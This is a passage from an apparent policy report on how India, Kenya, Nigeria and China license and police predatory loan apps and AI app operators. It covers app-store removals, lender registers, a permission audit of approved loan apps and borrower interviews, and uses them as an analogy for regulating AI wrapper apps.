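The most recent measure targets bank accounts instead of companies. Since September 2024 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, has shared a register of suspects with banks. It includes 3.2 million mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on money. By 30 June 2026 participating institutions had declined transactions worth about 257 billion rupees, according to NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud* (2026). These figures cover every kind of online fraud, and the ministry did not say how much involved loan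 apps.

The register probably works better against a fraud that empties someone's account than against a predatory lender. A borrower under threat wants the payment to go through, and if the bank declines it, the collector can give another account number and keep calling. Criminals seem to get accounts easily, given the figure of 3.2 million.

### Why the removal figures don't add up

Official replies, company statements and news stories give several totals for the apps that India and Google have acted against. These totals cover different periods and measure different things.

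| Period | Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to July 2022 | Over 2,500 | India's Ministry of Finance | Loan apps Google suspended or removed, out of 3,500 to 4,000 it reviewed |
| January to August 2022 | Over 2,000 | Lele, quoting Google | Loan apps Google removed |
| All of 2022 | Over 3,500 | Google | Loan apps that Google took any enforcement action against |
| September 2022 to August 2023 | Over 2,200 | India's Ministry of Finance | Loan apps removed from the Play Store |
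| Up to July 2026 | 87 | Indian government | Loan apps the IT ministry blocked by formal order |
| Up to June 2026 | 3,718 | NDTV, quoting the home ministry | Fraudulent apps of all kinds blocked, including loan apps |

Adding Google's figures for 2022 to the ministry's would count many apps twice, since the year overlaps with both of the ministry's periods. Google's 3,500 is also a different measure. Inc42's *Google Took Action Against 3,500 Lending Apps In India In 2022* (2023) quotes the company's wording as "enforcement action, including removal of apps", so some of these apps may only have had to make changes. Benzinga, however, reported all 3,500 as removals.

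Only the ministry's two figures cover separate periods, with a gap in August 2022. Together they come to at least 4,700 removals. This total counts listings, so one operator with twenty apps would add twenty to it, and a single app that came back under five names would add five.

Google reviewed at most 4,000 loan apps by July 2022 and removed over 2,500, leaving at most 1,500. That was probably still well above the number that licensed lenders used, since the later allow list had only 442 entries. In the year from September 2022, Google removed more than 2,200 apps. Even if those included all 1,500 remaining apps, at least 700 must have arrived after the review or been missed by it. If most of the allow-listed apps stayed, the number is above 1,000.

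The calculation is rough because the ministry gave only rounded totals and the review may not have covered every loan app. Still, it is consistent with the expectation that new apps appear after mass removals, and new apps kept appearing during the allow list's first year. Some of them may have had new owners.

A fall in removals would be no easier to interpret. If the directory rule works, Google refuses unlisted apps before they appear in its store, so they are never counted as removals. Google's *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2022* (2023) reported that the company had kept 1.43 million apps of all kinds out of the store that year, far more than the number of removals. Fewer removals could mean better screening before apps appear, fewer attempts, or illegal lenders presenting their apps as something else.

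### The orders of 2026

The cybercrime centre has continued to find illegal loan apps in the Play Store since January 2026, when Google's directory rule began to apply to every loan app there. On 30 March it ordered Google to remove six apps within 36 hours (The Week, 2026). On 21 July it gave Google three hours to remove five more, according to The Week's *Quick loans, hidden trap* (2026). It named another six on 7 August, and Outlook Business found that they were gone by 12 August. On 19 August it issued a notice for three more, and Outlook Business reported that Google complied.

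These four notices cover 20 apps, far fewer than the thousands removed from 2021 to 2023. The figures are not directly comparable, though, because the notices include only apps that a government unit identified, not those Google removed on its own. The finance ministry's reply in March 2026 gave no newer figure for Google's removals.

According to the notices, the 20 apps collected identity details and contacts, and charged exorbitant rates after promising quick approval and low interest. The centre says that the apps advertised on the Play Store. If so, Google was earning money from lenders that its own rules excluded, which is the conflict of interest in Kraakman's second condition.

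It is unclear how they passed the directory check. A lender can avoid the check by not declaring that its app offers loans. India TV reported that the centre's public warnings in 2025 already included apps presented as financial calculators. Google now requires every developer to declare whether an app has financial features and blocks updates until they do, but this also relies on developers to report accurately.

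Shortening the removal deadline from 36 hours to three has a limited effect because the deadline is counted from the notice. An app that has been lending for two months has already collected its borrowers' contacts, and removing the listing does not delete that data or cancel the debts. The operator loses new customers, but existing borrowers still get collection calls.

Under the formal route, Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, the IT ministry can order internet companies to block an app after a set procedure. A government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, put the number of loan apps blocked this way at 87 in February 2025, and the government gave the same total in December 2025 and July 2026. Either the ministry blocked no more loan apps in those 17 months or officials repeated an old figure. The total is also lower than the 94 apps in the earlier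 emergency order, perhaps because some of their owners produced the papers.

The cybercrime centre's notices use another provision, Section 79(3)(b), under which a platform that ignores official notice of illegal content can lose its legal protection for what others publish on it. This is quicker, and it works against any company that wants to keep that protection. The centre has also begun using these notices with hosting services. According to a Reuters count cited by Outlook Business, in August 2026 the centre flagged at least 57 websites and databases on Firebase, Google's hosting service for app developers, for malware and theft of financial data.

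### Relaunches and harm

None of the official totals shows how many apps were old ones under a new name, because the totals only count listings. Finding out would require comparing the code, servers and payment accounts of removed apps with those of new ones.

The available testimony suggests that many removed apps are relaunched. Lal told Bhattacharjee that ten new apps arrived for every ten that disappeared. Lal had reported about 5,600 illegal apps in several countries over about 15 months, and said that about 200 were still in Apple's store, compared with 40 to 50 in Google's. One app reached the top ten finance apps in Apple's Indian store within ten days of its release. Lal expected it to last about another week and thought its owners had planned for that. The interview appeared on the website of a company that sells fraud checks, and the numbers depend on Lal's own judgement of which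 apps were illegal. Still, they suggest that the Indian totals, which mostly concern Google, leave out a good part of the problem.

Some lenders leave the app stores altogether. The Week reports that operators circulate cloned apps and send download links through Telegram channels, WhatsApp messages and social media advertisements. In 2022, Indian authorities pressed Google to act against loan apps that spread through websites and other downloads, according to Tech Observer. Google has since announced that certified Android phones will install only apps whose developers have verified their identity, wherever the app comes from. That would extend the store's identity check to these downloads, but not its directory check.

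The evidence on harm is even weaker. In the state of Telangana, complaints about fraudulent loan apps rose sharply in 2025, after four years of removals and with an allow list in place. The rise could mean that harassment increased or that more people knew where to complain, since the government advertised a helpline and a reporting website during those years. The working group's 2,562 complaints cannot serve as a baseline because they came through a different portal.

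Annual surveys asking borrowers whether a collector had threatened them or called their relatives would measure the trend far better. In March 2026 two members of parliament asked the finance ministry how much money illegal loan apps had extorted, and how many cases the authorities had registered in each of the past five years. The ministry answered that policing was a matter for the states, and gave no figures.

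## Licensing records: lenders in Kenya and Nigeria, AI services in China

India's Reserve Bank built its directory from lenders it already supervised. Kenya's central bank had no such list in 2022 because loan apps there had operated with almost no oversight, so it had to build a register from firms that applied to join. A regulator of AI apps would have to do the same. Nigeria did something similar through a consumer-protection agency. China already keeps a register of AI apps, which makes it the closest real case of licensing wrappers.

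### What a Kenyan lender has to show

Kenya's parliament gave the central bank power over digital lenders in 2021. The Central Bank of Kenya (2022) issued regulations that took effect on 22 April 2022 and forbid anyone to run a digital credit business without a licence. Banks, microfinance institutions and savings co-operatives are exempt because other laws cover them. Businesses whose lending is incidental to selling goods or services are also exempt.

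An applicant must be a company, and its application must include 21 listed items plus anything else the bank asks for. Some are simple copies, such as the certificate of incorporation. Others depend on outsiders: an independent check of the firm's computer systems, an agreement with the phone company or other service that will carry the loans, and evidence of where the firm's money comes from. Every director, senior officer and individual holding 10% or more of the shares needs a certificate of good conduct, a tax certificate and a credit report. The applicant must also name the beneficial owner behind each shareholding on the form, which is information an informal intermediary would want to hide.

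The burden on applicants is mostly paperwork, since the fees are small and the regulations set no minimum capital. An application costs 5,000 shillings (about $40) and a licence costs 20,000 shillings (about $150) a year.

A licensed lender may not threaten borrowers, message their phone contacts or post their details online to shame them. It needs the bank's written approval before launching a new loan product or changing its pricing model. The bank can fine it up to 500,000 shillings for a breach, plus up to 10,000 for each day the breach continues. The maximum fixed fine is small, equal to about 29 average loans. *CBK Licenses 29 New Digital Lenders, Bringing Total to 281* (Ngugi, 2026) gives the average loan as about 17,200 shillings.

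The main threat to a lender is losing its licence. Before revoking a licence, the bank must notify the lender in writing and hear its side, and the lender then has 14 days to ask for a review. Critics of gatekeeper power object that private companies close accounts without these protections.

### Google makes the licence a condition of listing

In Kenya, the penalty for lenders that never applied for a licence came from Google's Play Store. TechCrunch's *Google clamps down on illegal loan apps in Kenya, Nigeria* reported that Google would lock out loan apps that could not show proof of a licence by the end of January 2023. According to TechCrunch, a lender whose application was still pending could get interim approval for 45 days, after which it had to declare again that it was still waiting.

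Google's *Financial Services* policy now accepts only companies listed in the central bank's public directory. The policy already had this condition in March 2023, when *Google takes some Kenyan loan apps off Play Store* (Kagonye, 2023) quoted it. Lenders with pending applications could not meet the condition, so it is unclear how many of them stayed in the store through the interim route.

The Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) gives each company's name, addresses, telephone number, email and licence date. Unlike India's directory, it doesn't list apps, so Google has to decide for itself whether a developer account belongs to the company it names. The first three entries in the August 2026 edition give Gmail addresses, and a reviewer can't confirm that a lender like this is behind an app by checking for an email from the lender's own web domain.

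The only count of the policy's effect on the Play Store comes from journalists. Njanja, in *Google removes hundreds of Kenya-focused loan apps from Play Store*, reported that TechCrunch had found 657 apps in the store's finance category in early February 2023 and 198 by late March, a fall of 70%. Only 22 lenders had a licence in January.

The category also includes banking and investment apps, so the 198 apps that remained were not all lenders, and the 459 that disappeared may not all have been either. Google did not say how many loan apps it had removed. More apps disappeared than the 381 firms that had applied for a licence, which suggests that many lenders had not applied, that some ran several apps, or that Google also removed apps that made no loans. The two counts were about seven weeks apart, too short a gap to show whether the missing apps later returned.

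### Two-thirds of applicants still without a licence

The central bank has licensed lenders in batches, slowly at first and faster since 2025.

| Date | Lenders licensed | Applications since March 2022 | Share licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 10 | 288 | 3% |
| January 2023 | 22 | 381 | 6% |
| June 2025 | 126 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 195 | – | – |
| April 2026 | 227 | Over 800 | 25–28% |
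| July 2026 | 252 | Over 800 | 28–31% |
| September 2026 | 281 | Over 900 | 28–31% |

The last three shares are ranges because the bank gives only round numbers for applications. The July figures come from the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), and the September ones from Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). The share barely moved over the summer because new applications arrived about as fast as the bank approved old ones.

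Between December 2025 and September 2026 the bank licensed 86 lenders, fewer than ten a month. At that rate, it would need more than five years to license the remaining 620 or more applicants, if all of them qualified.

The regulations give the bank 60 days to license an applicant that meets the requirements, but the 60 days start only when the application is complete. The bank says that most of the remaining applicants have yet to send in documents, and it has urged them to do so. Some are presumably small firms struggling with the 21 items, and others may be in no hurry. A lender already in business in April 2022 could apply within six months and keep lending until the bank decided. That rule gave a lender that might not qualify a good reason to apply, but it also discouraged the lender from completing its application, because a refusal would end its permission to lend. The bank's announcement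 does not separate the two groups or give the number of applications the bank has refused.

The law let an existing lender keep operating while its licence application was pending, but Google could still shut it out of the main place where customers looked for it. Semafor's *Google is Africa’s fintech loan regulator* reported that nearly 300 companies were waiting for approval in early 2023, and that at least 83% of African smartphones ran Android. "It's not just an inconvenience, it's millions of dollars in jeopardy," said Ali Hussein, who chaired the Association of Fintechs in Kenya. A lender that relied on Google's interim approval for two years would have had to renew it about 16 times. A company that wanted to start lending after April 2022 was worse off, since it could not lend until it had a licence.

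Hussein wanted Google to get the central bank's list of applicants and keep their apps in the store until the bank rejected them. This would have protected honest firms from the bank's delays. It would also have let any predatory lender stay in the store by filing a $40 application, possibly for years because so many files were incomplete.

### More lending, and lenders outside the register

The market has kept growing under licensing. According to Capital FM's *CBK* (2026), licensed digital lenders' outstanding loans rose from 55.2 billion shillings in December 2024 to 110.1 billion a year later, and active loan accounts rose from 3.9 million to 6.74 million. The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) gives a total of 153.8 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) in outstanding loans for June 2026.

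In its licensing announcements, the central bank said that licensed lenders had granted loans totaling 150.56 billion in May and 165.1 billion in August. Both figures are almost certainly loans outstanding, because lenders cannot be owed more in June than they had lent in all the years up to May.

Some of the growth comes from counting loans that already existed, because a lender's loans enter the statistics only once the central bank licenses it. The number of licensed lenders rose from 85 to 195 during 2025, faster than lending did, so newly counted loans could explain much of that year's increase. (Capital FM dates the 85 figure to the end of 2023, but the central bank announced it in October 2024.) In the first eight months of 2026, lending rose by 50% and the number of licensed lenders by 29%, so either the established lenders were growing or the newcomers were larger than average.

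None of this covers lenders without a licence. In 2022, *The Unintended Consequences of Kenya's Unsecured Lending Space* described a private Facebook group for loan-app victims that had more than 3,000 members. Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers' privacy to recover debts* (2024) reported that many unregulated apps were still operating, often under changed names, and that a shortage of resources had slowed the data-protection regulator's response to complaints. This matches the pattern in India, but neither source counts the unregulated lenders. Kenya's central bank asks the public to report them by email, and monthly totals of those reports would be a useful start.

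Lenders can also reach customers without an app. Many Kenyan loans are made through USSD codes, short numbers that customers dial to open a text menu on any phone, with no internet connection. Google has no control over these codes, but phone companies do because they have to connect them. The regulations require a lender's application to include an agreement with the phone company, but they don't require the phone company to check for a licence before connecting the lender. Messaging bots present a similar gap, with Telegram or WhatsApp in the phone company's place.

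### Nigeria: quick approvals, then an injunction

Nigeria made the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which regulates business conduct in general, responsible for registering digital lenders. In March 2022 the commission raided the offices of seven of them, including Sokoloan, whose app had a million downloads. It issued an interim framework for registering lenders later that year. According to TechCrunch, lenders had to declare their fees and show how they took feedback and resolved complaints, among other things. Google made the commission's "verifiable approval letter" a condition of listing on the same day it did so for Kenya's licence.

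By January 2023 Nigeria's commission had approved about 110 lenders, fully or conditionally, while Kenya had licensed 22. Hussein cited the gap as evidence that Kenya was too slow, but it could equally mean that Nigeria asked for less. A conditional approval gets a firm into the app store sooner than a licence does, but it is a weaker assurance.

In 2025 the commission replaced this temporary arrangement with the Digital, Electronic, Online and Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations, which introduced fines of up to 100 million naira or 1% of a lender's turnover. Besides loan apps, the regulations cover airtime credit, in which a customer borrows call time and repays it at the next top-up.

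On 15 April 2026 the Federal High Court in Lagos suspended the regulations in a case brought by the Wireless Application Service Providers Association of Nigeria, whose members sell services over mobile networks. The interim injunction applies while the case proceeds and does not settle whether the regulations are lawful. On 28 June 2026 the commission was still treating them as suspended, according to *FCCPC denies expanding Nigeria’s licensed loan App list* (Fabunmi, 2026).

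That article concerns a false report that the commission had approved 48 more apps, for a total of 505. The commission replied that it had issued no new approvals and was obeying the court. P.M. News, which printed the denial, had published the false total a day earlier. A borrower trying to check whether a lender was approved could easily have made the same mistake.

The injunction against the regulations probably hurts new lenders most, and it may have closed the Play Store to them. Google still asks for an approval letter, and its policy still refers to the 2022 framework, "as may be amended". Lenders that already have a letter can show it, but new lenders can't get one while the commission is issuing none.

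The suit also shows a risk of broad licensing rules. Predatory loan apps are unlikely to sue a regulator, because they would have to identify themselves in court. Airtime companies have lawyers and a trade association, and their challenge took down the rules for loan apps too. A law that licensed every service built on a foundation model would give many more firms a reason to sue, including some of the largest in the world.

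It is harder to trace where lenders went after removal in Nigeria than in Kenya. Sokoloan was gone from the Play Store by early 2023, but the missing listing doesn't show whether its owners stopped lending, reached borrowers by other means, or returned under a new name. The commission could raid Sokoloan because it knew where the office was, whereas an operator with no office would have lost only its listing.

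### China: filing a model, registering an app

Chinese rules distinguish the company that supplies a model from the operator that builds an app on it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. They don't cover companies that use a model only for their own work. A provider is any organisation or individual that uses the technology to offer such a service, so an operator can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that someone else trained the model.

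Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has two procedures. A company that offers its own model to the public goes through the full filing. An operator whose app only calls a filed model through an API completes a much simpler registration with the regulator's local office. The operator must then display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the app's product page.

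The full filing is demanding. Technical guidance from February 2024 calls for developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers draw a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first risk listed for testing is content that violates "core socialist values", so the filing is partly a censorship tool. A government worried mainly about scams and fake doctors would need a different test.

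Dr Amina's operator could register fairly easily if it used a Chinese model with a filing. It would then put the number on the bot's page, so a parent could look it up and the regulator would know whom to contact. An operator that used ChatGPT would have no number to show, because OpenAI does not offer the service in mainland China.

By the end of 2024 the Chinese regulator had recorded 302 filed services and 105 registered apps or features, and both totals have grown since. It is odd for models to outnumber the apps built on them by almost three to one. By comparison, the 2025 sample described earlier implied at least 2,300 working apps with a language-model feature in the American App Store alone. Local registration was new in 2024, and an app that can't sway public opinion may not need to register, which explains some of the difference. But these reasons are unlikely to explain all of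 it, and many Chinese wrappers were probably running without registration.

Since January 2023, China's rules on synthetic media have required app stores to check an app's security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Shortly before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed a number of ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed a government permit. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask each developer whether an app generates content and, if so, check how the app labels it.

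The measures themselves carry mild penalties. Where no other law sets a punishment, the authorities can issue a warning, publicly criticise the provider and order it to fix the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The final text dropped an earlier draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Other laws, such as those on data protection, carry heavier penalties.

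Local offices have used these powers on small wrappers. In Chongqing, regulators warned firms whose websites offered ChatGPT without approval and told them to stop. A national campaign that began in April 2025 listed AI products without a filing or registration among its first targets. By June the regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, chatbots and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a service such as WeChat. That is over thirty times the number of apps registered by the end of 2024. The total covers products that broke various rules, not just unregistered wrappers, but it suggests the register held only a small part of the market. Resellers of model access without Chinese registration are another gap.

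A displayed number doesn't prove that an app uses the model the number belongs to. A wrapper could copy the number of a well-known model and run on a different one, much as Indian scammers copied the details of real finance companies. The regulator's lists would confirm that the number exists, but only the model developer could confirm that the app uses its model, because it can see which accounts call it.

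### Coverage, speed, law and cost

| | Kenya | Nigeria | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Digital lenders that no other law regulates | Digital lenders; airtime credit too under the 2025 rules | Public AI services that can influence opinion; a lighter procedure for wrappers |
| How many have it | 281 in September 2026 | About 110 in January 2023; later totals disputed | 302 models and 105 apps at the end of 2024 |
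| Early pace | 22 in the first ten months | About 110 in the first year | 105 apps by the end of 2024 |
| Legal basis | Act of parliament and regulations | Commission's regulations, which a court suspended in April 2026 | Rules made by government agencies |
| Burden on a small firm | Low fees, 21 items of paperwork | Lighter under the 2022 framework | Heavy for a model developer, light for a wrapper |

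Nobody knows what share of lenders or apps these registers cover, because the number of unlicensed lenders or unregistered apps is unknown in all three countries. In Kenya, the gap between applicants and licences includes only firms that applied to the central bank. Audits of approved apps have found that abuse sometimes continues after licensing.

At Kenya's pace of under ten approvals a month, a regulator would need about twenty years to work through the 2,300 or more AI wrappers estimated for one app store, and most of them would be gone by then. China instead examines a few hundred models closely and requires little more from the apps than a name, an address and a number. This concentrates the work where there are fewest firms to inspect, but the regulator learns little about what a wrapper does with the model. A bot that poses as a paediatrician could register as easily as one that helps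 with homework.

Kenya's scheme rests on an act of parliament, so it should be harder to overturn than one an agency wrote on its own authority. Parliament has already amended the act once, in 2024, to bring in all lenders that don't take deposits, because the word "digital" had caused confusion over who needed a licence. In China a company can challenge a particular penalty in court but cannot sue to strike down agency rules of this kind. That makes the Chinese system the least likely of the three to be overturned, though few other countries would want to copy this limit on lawsuits.

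### The case that strict licensing shuts people out

Many borrowers use digital lenders because banks won't serve them, given weak identification systems and tiny loan sizes. Digital lenders judge their creditworthiness from smartphone data instead. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), Wycklife Ochola, who heads the small-loan company OYA Micro-Credit Kenya, says that digital services widen access to opportunities and finance. Techsoma puts commercial banks' loan books in Kenya at over 3.7 trillion shillings. Digital lenders' loans equal only about 4% of that, but they go to people with few alternatives. On this view, while a good lender waits for a licence, its customers borrow from someone worse or can't borrow at all.

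Kenya's figures count against the strongest version of this objection. Licensed lending tripled between December 2024 and August 2026 under one of the stricter regimes in Africa, though part of the increase may have been relabelling. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because the totals leave out lenders that gave up on the application or never started a business, and the borrowers they would have served. More credit is also not always good for borrowers, since some take a second loan to pay off the first.

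Google's ban on reading contacts and photos also removes data that an honest lender might have used to judge someone with no credit history. Few people would drop the ban for that reason, though it hurts applicants without a bank record most.

The central bank's latest proposed rules partly address the concern. TechCabal's *Kenya’s central bank to licence non-bank lenders with loan books exceeding $155,000* describes a plan to require licences only from lenders whose capital, borrowings or loan book reach 20 million shillings. Smaller lenders would only have to register. Like China's split between models and apps, this puts the heavier duty on the larger party.

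The Central Bank of Kenya has not shown that it knows what the rules will cost. The cost-benefit section of its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) concludes that there will be no extra cost, because the regulations "will only affect banks which violate the Banking Act". The regulations cover lenders that aren't banks, so the passage looks copied from another document. In October 2026, Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* reported that the bank's governor, Kamau Thugge, was raising these lenders' fees.

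Makers of small AI apps could make the inclusion argument at least as strongly. A two-person firm that puts farming advice into a local language has less money than most lenders, and its product is less likely to ruin anyone. The firm could easily manage a register that cost $40 and took a week, but having to file 21 documents and wait several years would probably end the project.

A size threshold, however, gives operators a reason to stay small. A Kenyan lender could divide its loans among several companies, each under 20 million shillings, and an AI operator could divide its service among several accounts and app names at almost no cost. One defence is Google's policy for Pakistan, which lets each licensed finance company publish only one loan app. A developer that tries to publish a second for the same lender risks losing its account and every account linked to it.

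## Audits and borrower interviews: how approved loan apps behave

A register lists who may lend, but it doesn't record what a lender's app does on a borrower's phone. Most public information about the apps' behavior comes from reporters, university researchers and borrowers.

### Reporters test Google's ban

In January 2020, five months after Google announced its worldwide ban on loans due in full within 60 days, Bloomberg looked at how the ban was working in Kenya. The National published the article as *Google's global ban of short-term payday lending apps fails to take effect*. Five of the ten most popular free apps in Kenya's Play Store on 15 January were lenders. All five listings promised at least 61 days to repay, but users of all five complained of much shorter terms. One customer of iPesa, the top-ranked app, reported a 14-day limit, and a representative of another lender, Zenka,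 told a customer on the store page that loans ran for up to 30 days.

Some lenders may have misunderstood the rule. Branch, a San Francisco company that lends widely in Kenya, thought it could comply by offering a 62-day option alongside its shorter loans. A Google spokesman said the policy prohibited any app offering short-term loans, but would not say how many apps the company had acted against.

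A year later, Reuters' *Some lending apps thrive on India's Google Play despite policy violations* examined 50 popular loan apps in India and found that at least ten broke Google Play's rules. Four of them advertised 30-day loans. Reuters flagged these four to Google on 18 December 2020, and Google removed them within four days, though it later let one return. The other six were still in the store when the article appeared. Several apps' listings gave a minimum loan term of more than three months, but borrowers' screenshots showed loans due in 7 to 15 days.

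Anyone could have caught the first four by reading the apps' own advertising. Catching a lender that lied in its listing required taking out a loan or finding someone who had. In this small sample, the apps that disclosed breaking the rule lost their listings, while those that hid it kept theirs.

Neither check used a random sample, and both probably undercounted because they missed any lender whose borrowers didn't come forward. But they were quick, and the second had an effect. Frey announced Google's wider review of Indian loan apps three days after the Reuters story, although she credited reports from users and government agencies.

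### Turning legal text into a phone check

An inspector can check some rules by reading an app's code, without borrowing any money. Every Android app contains a file called the manifest, which lists the permissions it may use. An app can't open the phone's address book unless its manifest declares the contacts permission. If a rule forbids lenders to read contacts, an app that declares this permission probably breaks it.

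Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *The Cost of Convenience*, used this to build an audit method called LoanWatch. They first translated the rules into permissions. Google's policy already names eight permissions that loan apps may not request, but national regulations are in ordinary legal language. Two Android security experts translated these by hand, which took several hours per country. The researchers then gave the same texts to three language models. One model missed several items, so they combined the answers of the other two and had experts check the result. The computing took less than two minutes per regulation.

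The researchers counted only outright bans, not rules that allow access with the user's consent. Indonesia's rules rely on consent, so no Indonesian app could fail the national test at this stage.

Next, software read each app's manifest, searched its code for commands that collect sensitive data, and traced whether that data could reach a command that sends it over the internet. Finally, the researchers ran the suspicious apps on a phone with monitoring software and watched what the apps read and sent.

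The sample came from public registers in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines in July 2025. It included about 435 apps, roughly 340 of them approved by a regulator. The rest had been delisted, meaning that regulators had struck them off or, in Nigeria, put them on a watch list. The paper's totals vary by up to three apps between passages, which doesn't affect the results.

Because Kenya's register doesn't list apps, the researchers searched for each licensed company's apps by hand. They found 32 or 33, about one for every four licensed lenders. Some of the other lenders probably lend through websites, which the study left out because websites don't request Android permissions. India had no public register at the time, but the same audit would now be possible there with its new directory of loan apps, which Google uses for screening.

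### Half of the approved apps broke a rule

| Country | Approved apps checked | Broke national rules | Broke Google's rules | Broke either one | Requested anything on the combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 27 |
| Kenya | 32 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 24 |
| Nigeria | 189 | 92 | 69 | 95 | 145 |
| Pakistan | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Philippines | 55 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 46 |
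| Total | 339 | 141 | 147 | 178 | 251 |

The researchers built the combined list from Google's eight permissions and the other high-risk ones that at least one country bans. The paper highlights the 251 apps, or 74%, that requested something on the list, but some of them broke no rule that applied to them. An app in Kenya, for example, can be counted because of a ban that exists only in Pakistan. Counting each app once, 178 of the approved apps, just over half, broke a rule that applied to them. The other 73 would have broken only a stricter rule that no regulator has yet adopted.

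The case for a stricter rule rests mainly on call logs. Google forbids loan apps from reading contacts but not the call log, which records the numbers a phone has called and received calls from. The call log may be more useful to a debt collector, because it shows whom the borrower has spoken to recently, while an address book also includes people the borrower no longer talks to. Nigeria forbids loan apps from reading either. Of the 26 approved Nigerian apps that broke national rules but not Google's, 23 requested the call log, so even perfect enforcement of Google's policy would not have kept them out.

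Approval made little difference to how often apps broke national rules. Across Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines, which publish lists of both approved and delisted apps, 50% of approved apps broke the rules, compared with 51% of delisted ones. Delisted apps did worse in Nigeria, and approved apps did worse in the other two countries, where the numbers are small.

The result suggests that regulators weren't checking permissions before approving apps. Akanji and colleagues draw the same conclusion, since anyone who opened the manifest would have seen the banned requests. The result doesn't show that approved lenders treat borrowers as badly as delisted ones, because a regulator may delist a lender for threats or hidden fees, which don't appear in a manifest. The delisted apps also came from online archives, which may hold old versions.

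A permission request also doesn't prove that an app uses the permission. A developer may have added it by mistake, or may want access to stored files so that a borrower can upload a payslip. The study describes Kenya's rule as a ban on accessing contacts for debt collection, but a manifest shows only that an app can read contacts, not why. Some of the 13 Kenyan apps might therefore have a defence. However, several apps in the study lent without any sensitive permissions, so a lender can't easily argue that the business requires them.

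### What the apps sent before sign-up

The monitored runs come closer than the code analysis to showing actual misuse. That analysis found 166 apps, approved and delisted, in which sensitive data could travel from the phone to the internet. The researchers started 148 of them, and the other 18 crashed, typically because they detected that the phone had been modified. Many apps demanded permissions as soon as they opened, then shut down or blocked further use if the tester refused.

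As soon as they had the permissions, 37 of the 148 apps began sending sensitive data, before the user had registered or asked for a loan. Of these, 29 sent the phone's location, two sent a list of installed apps, and six sent contacts, text messages, details of images and the list of installed apps. Those six took the material that collectors use for harassment. The paper does not separate approved from delisted apps in these counts.

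Six is almost certainly too low, because the test stopped at the registration screen and would have missed any lender that waits until the loan application to copy the address book. Going further would have required a real identity document, a local phone number and a bank account, and the researchers didn't think it right to invent borrowers. A test that followed a loan from application to default would need a regulator's help, for example with test identities that lenders' systems accept.

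The researchers sent their results to Google and the national regulators. Google confirmed that it had removed 93 of the apps and was still reviewing others. The paper's abstract attributes more than 300 million installs to the removed apps, but its introduction gives the same figure for all the apps that broke the rules, so it's unclear how many installs the removed apps had. The paper doesn't report whether any of them later returned without the banned permissions.

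As in the Reuters case, Google acted after outsiders gave it a list. This time, Google already had the files containing the evidence and its own list of eight permissions to check them against. It could run that check automatically on every loan app before listing it. The check would have caught the 147 apps that broke its rules, but not a lender that lied about its repayment terms.

### What borrowers know

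For *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, Munyendo, Acar and Aviv interviewed 20 loan-app users in Kenya in July 2021, before licensing began. The eight apps these borrowers most commonly used all required access to contacts, text messages, location and storage.

Borrowers understood the threat to their contacts well. Seventeen expected the lender to call or message people in their address book if they missed a payment, and one said an app had called her father-in-law about a debt of 6,000 shillings. But twelve didn't know why an app wanted access to their storage, and some said it didn't worry them for that reason, though such access can expose a borrower's photos.

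Half of the 20 interviewees were uncomfortable with the permissions but would grant them anyway. "When you need money, you won't care about privacy issues," one said. The group was small, and since 17 had a university degree, borrowers in general probably understand less about permissions. But better information would have changed little for people who already knew what the lender might do with their contacts.

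*How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 29 people in India on low and middle incomes. The lead researcher did the work as an intern at Google Research. Lenders often kept 20% to 25% of a loan as fees, and some borrowers paid these without ever verifying who the lender was. Several had accepted the terms without reading them. One woman compared handing over her phone's data to pledging gold for a loan. Many felt grateful, because banks had turned them away or asked for documents they didn't have, and local moneylenders had harassed them too.

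This gratitude matters for enforcement because borrowers whom lenders treated badly often blamed themselves and were too ashamed to tell anyone. One man lost his job after a lender sent his photograph and loan details to his friends and relatives. He attempted suicide, and said he had not told anyone how upset he was. A regulator that waits for complaints won't hear from people like him, so official complaint totals probably understate the harm by an unknown amount.

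Kim and Duvendack (2025), in *Fintech for the poor?*, spoke to borrowers in Nairobi's informal settlements, who described unlicensed lenders, aggressive collection and misuse of their data. The researchers conclude that Kenya's 2021 licensing law leaves significant gaps.

Borrowers were much more positive in a Nigerian experiment. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) surveyed people who had applied to one digital lender, and found that 86% called its terms fair and 94% did not regret borrowing. Applicants also did not underestimate how often they would borrow again. On average, they put the chance of doing so within 30 days at 62%, but only 42% did. The results show that a loan app can satisfy borrowers. However, a lender that lets economists study its customers is probably better than most, so the results don't show that Nigerian loan apps usually satisfy theirs.

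The broadest evidence on complaints comes from Kenya, where Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,000 users of digital financial services at markets in two cities and two rural counties. Their *Financial Consumer Protection Survey*, conducted for the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), is not nationally representative, and most of its questions also cover mobile money and bank accounts.

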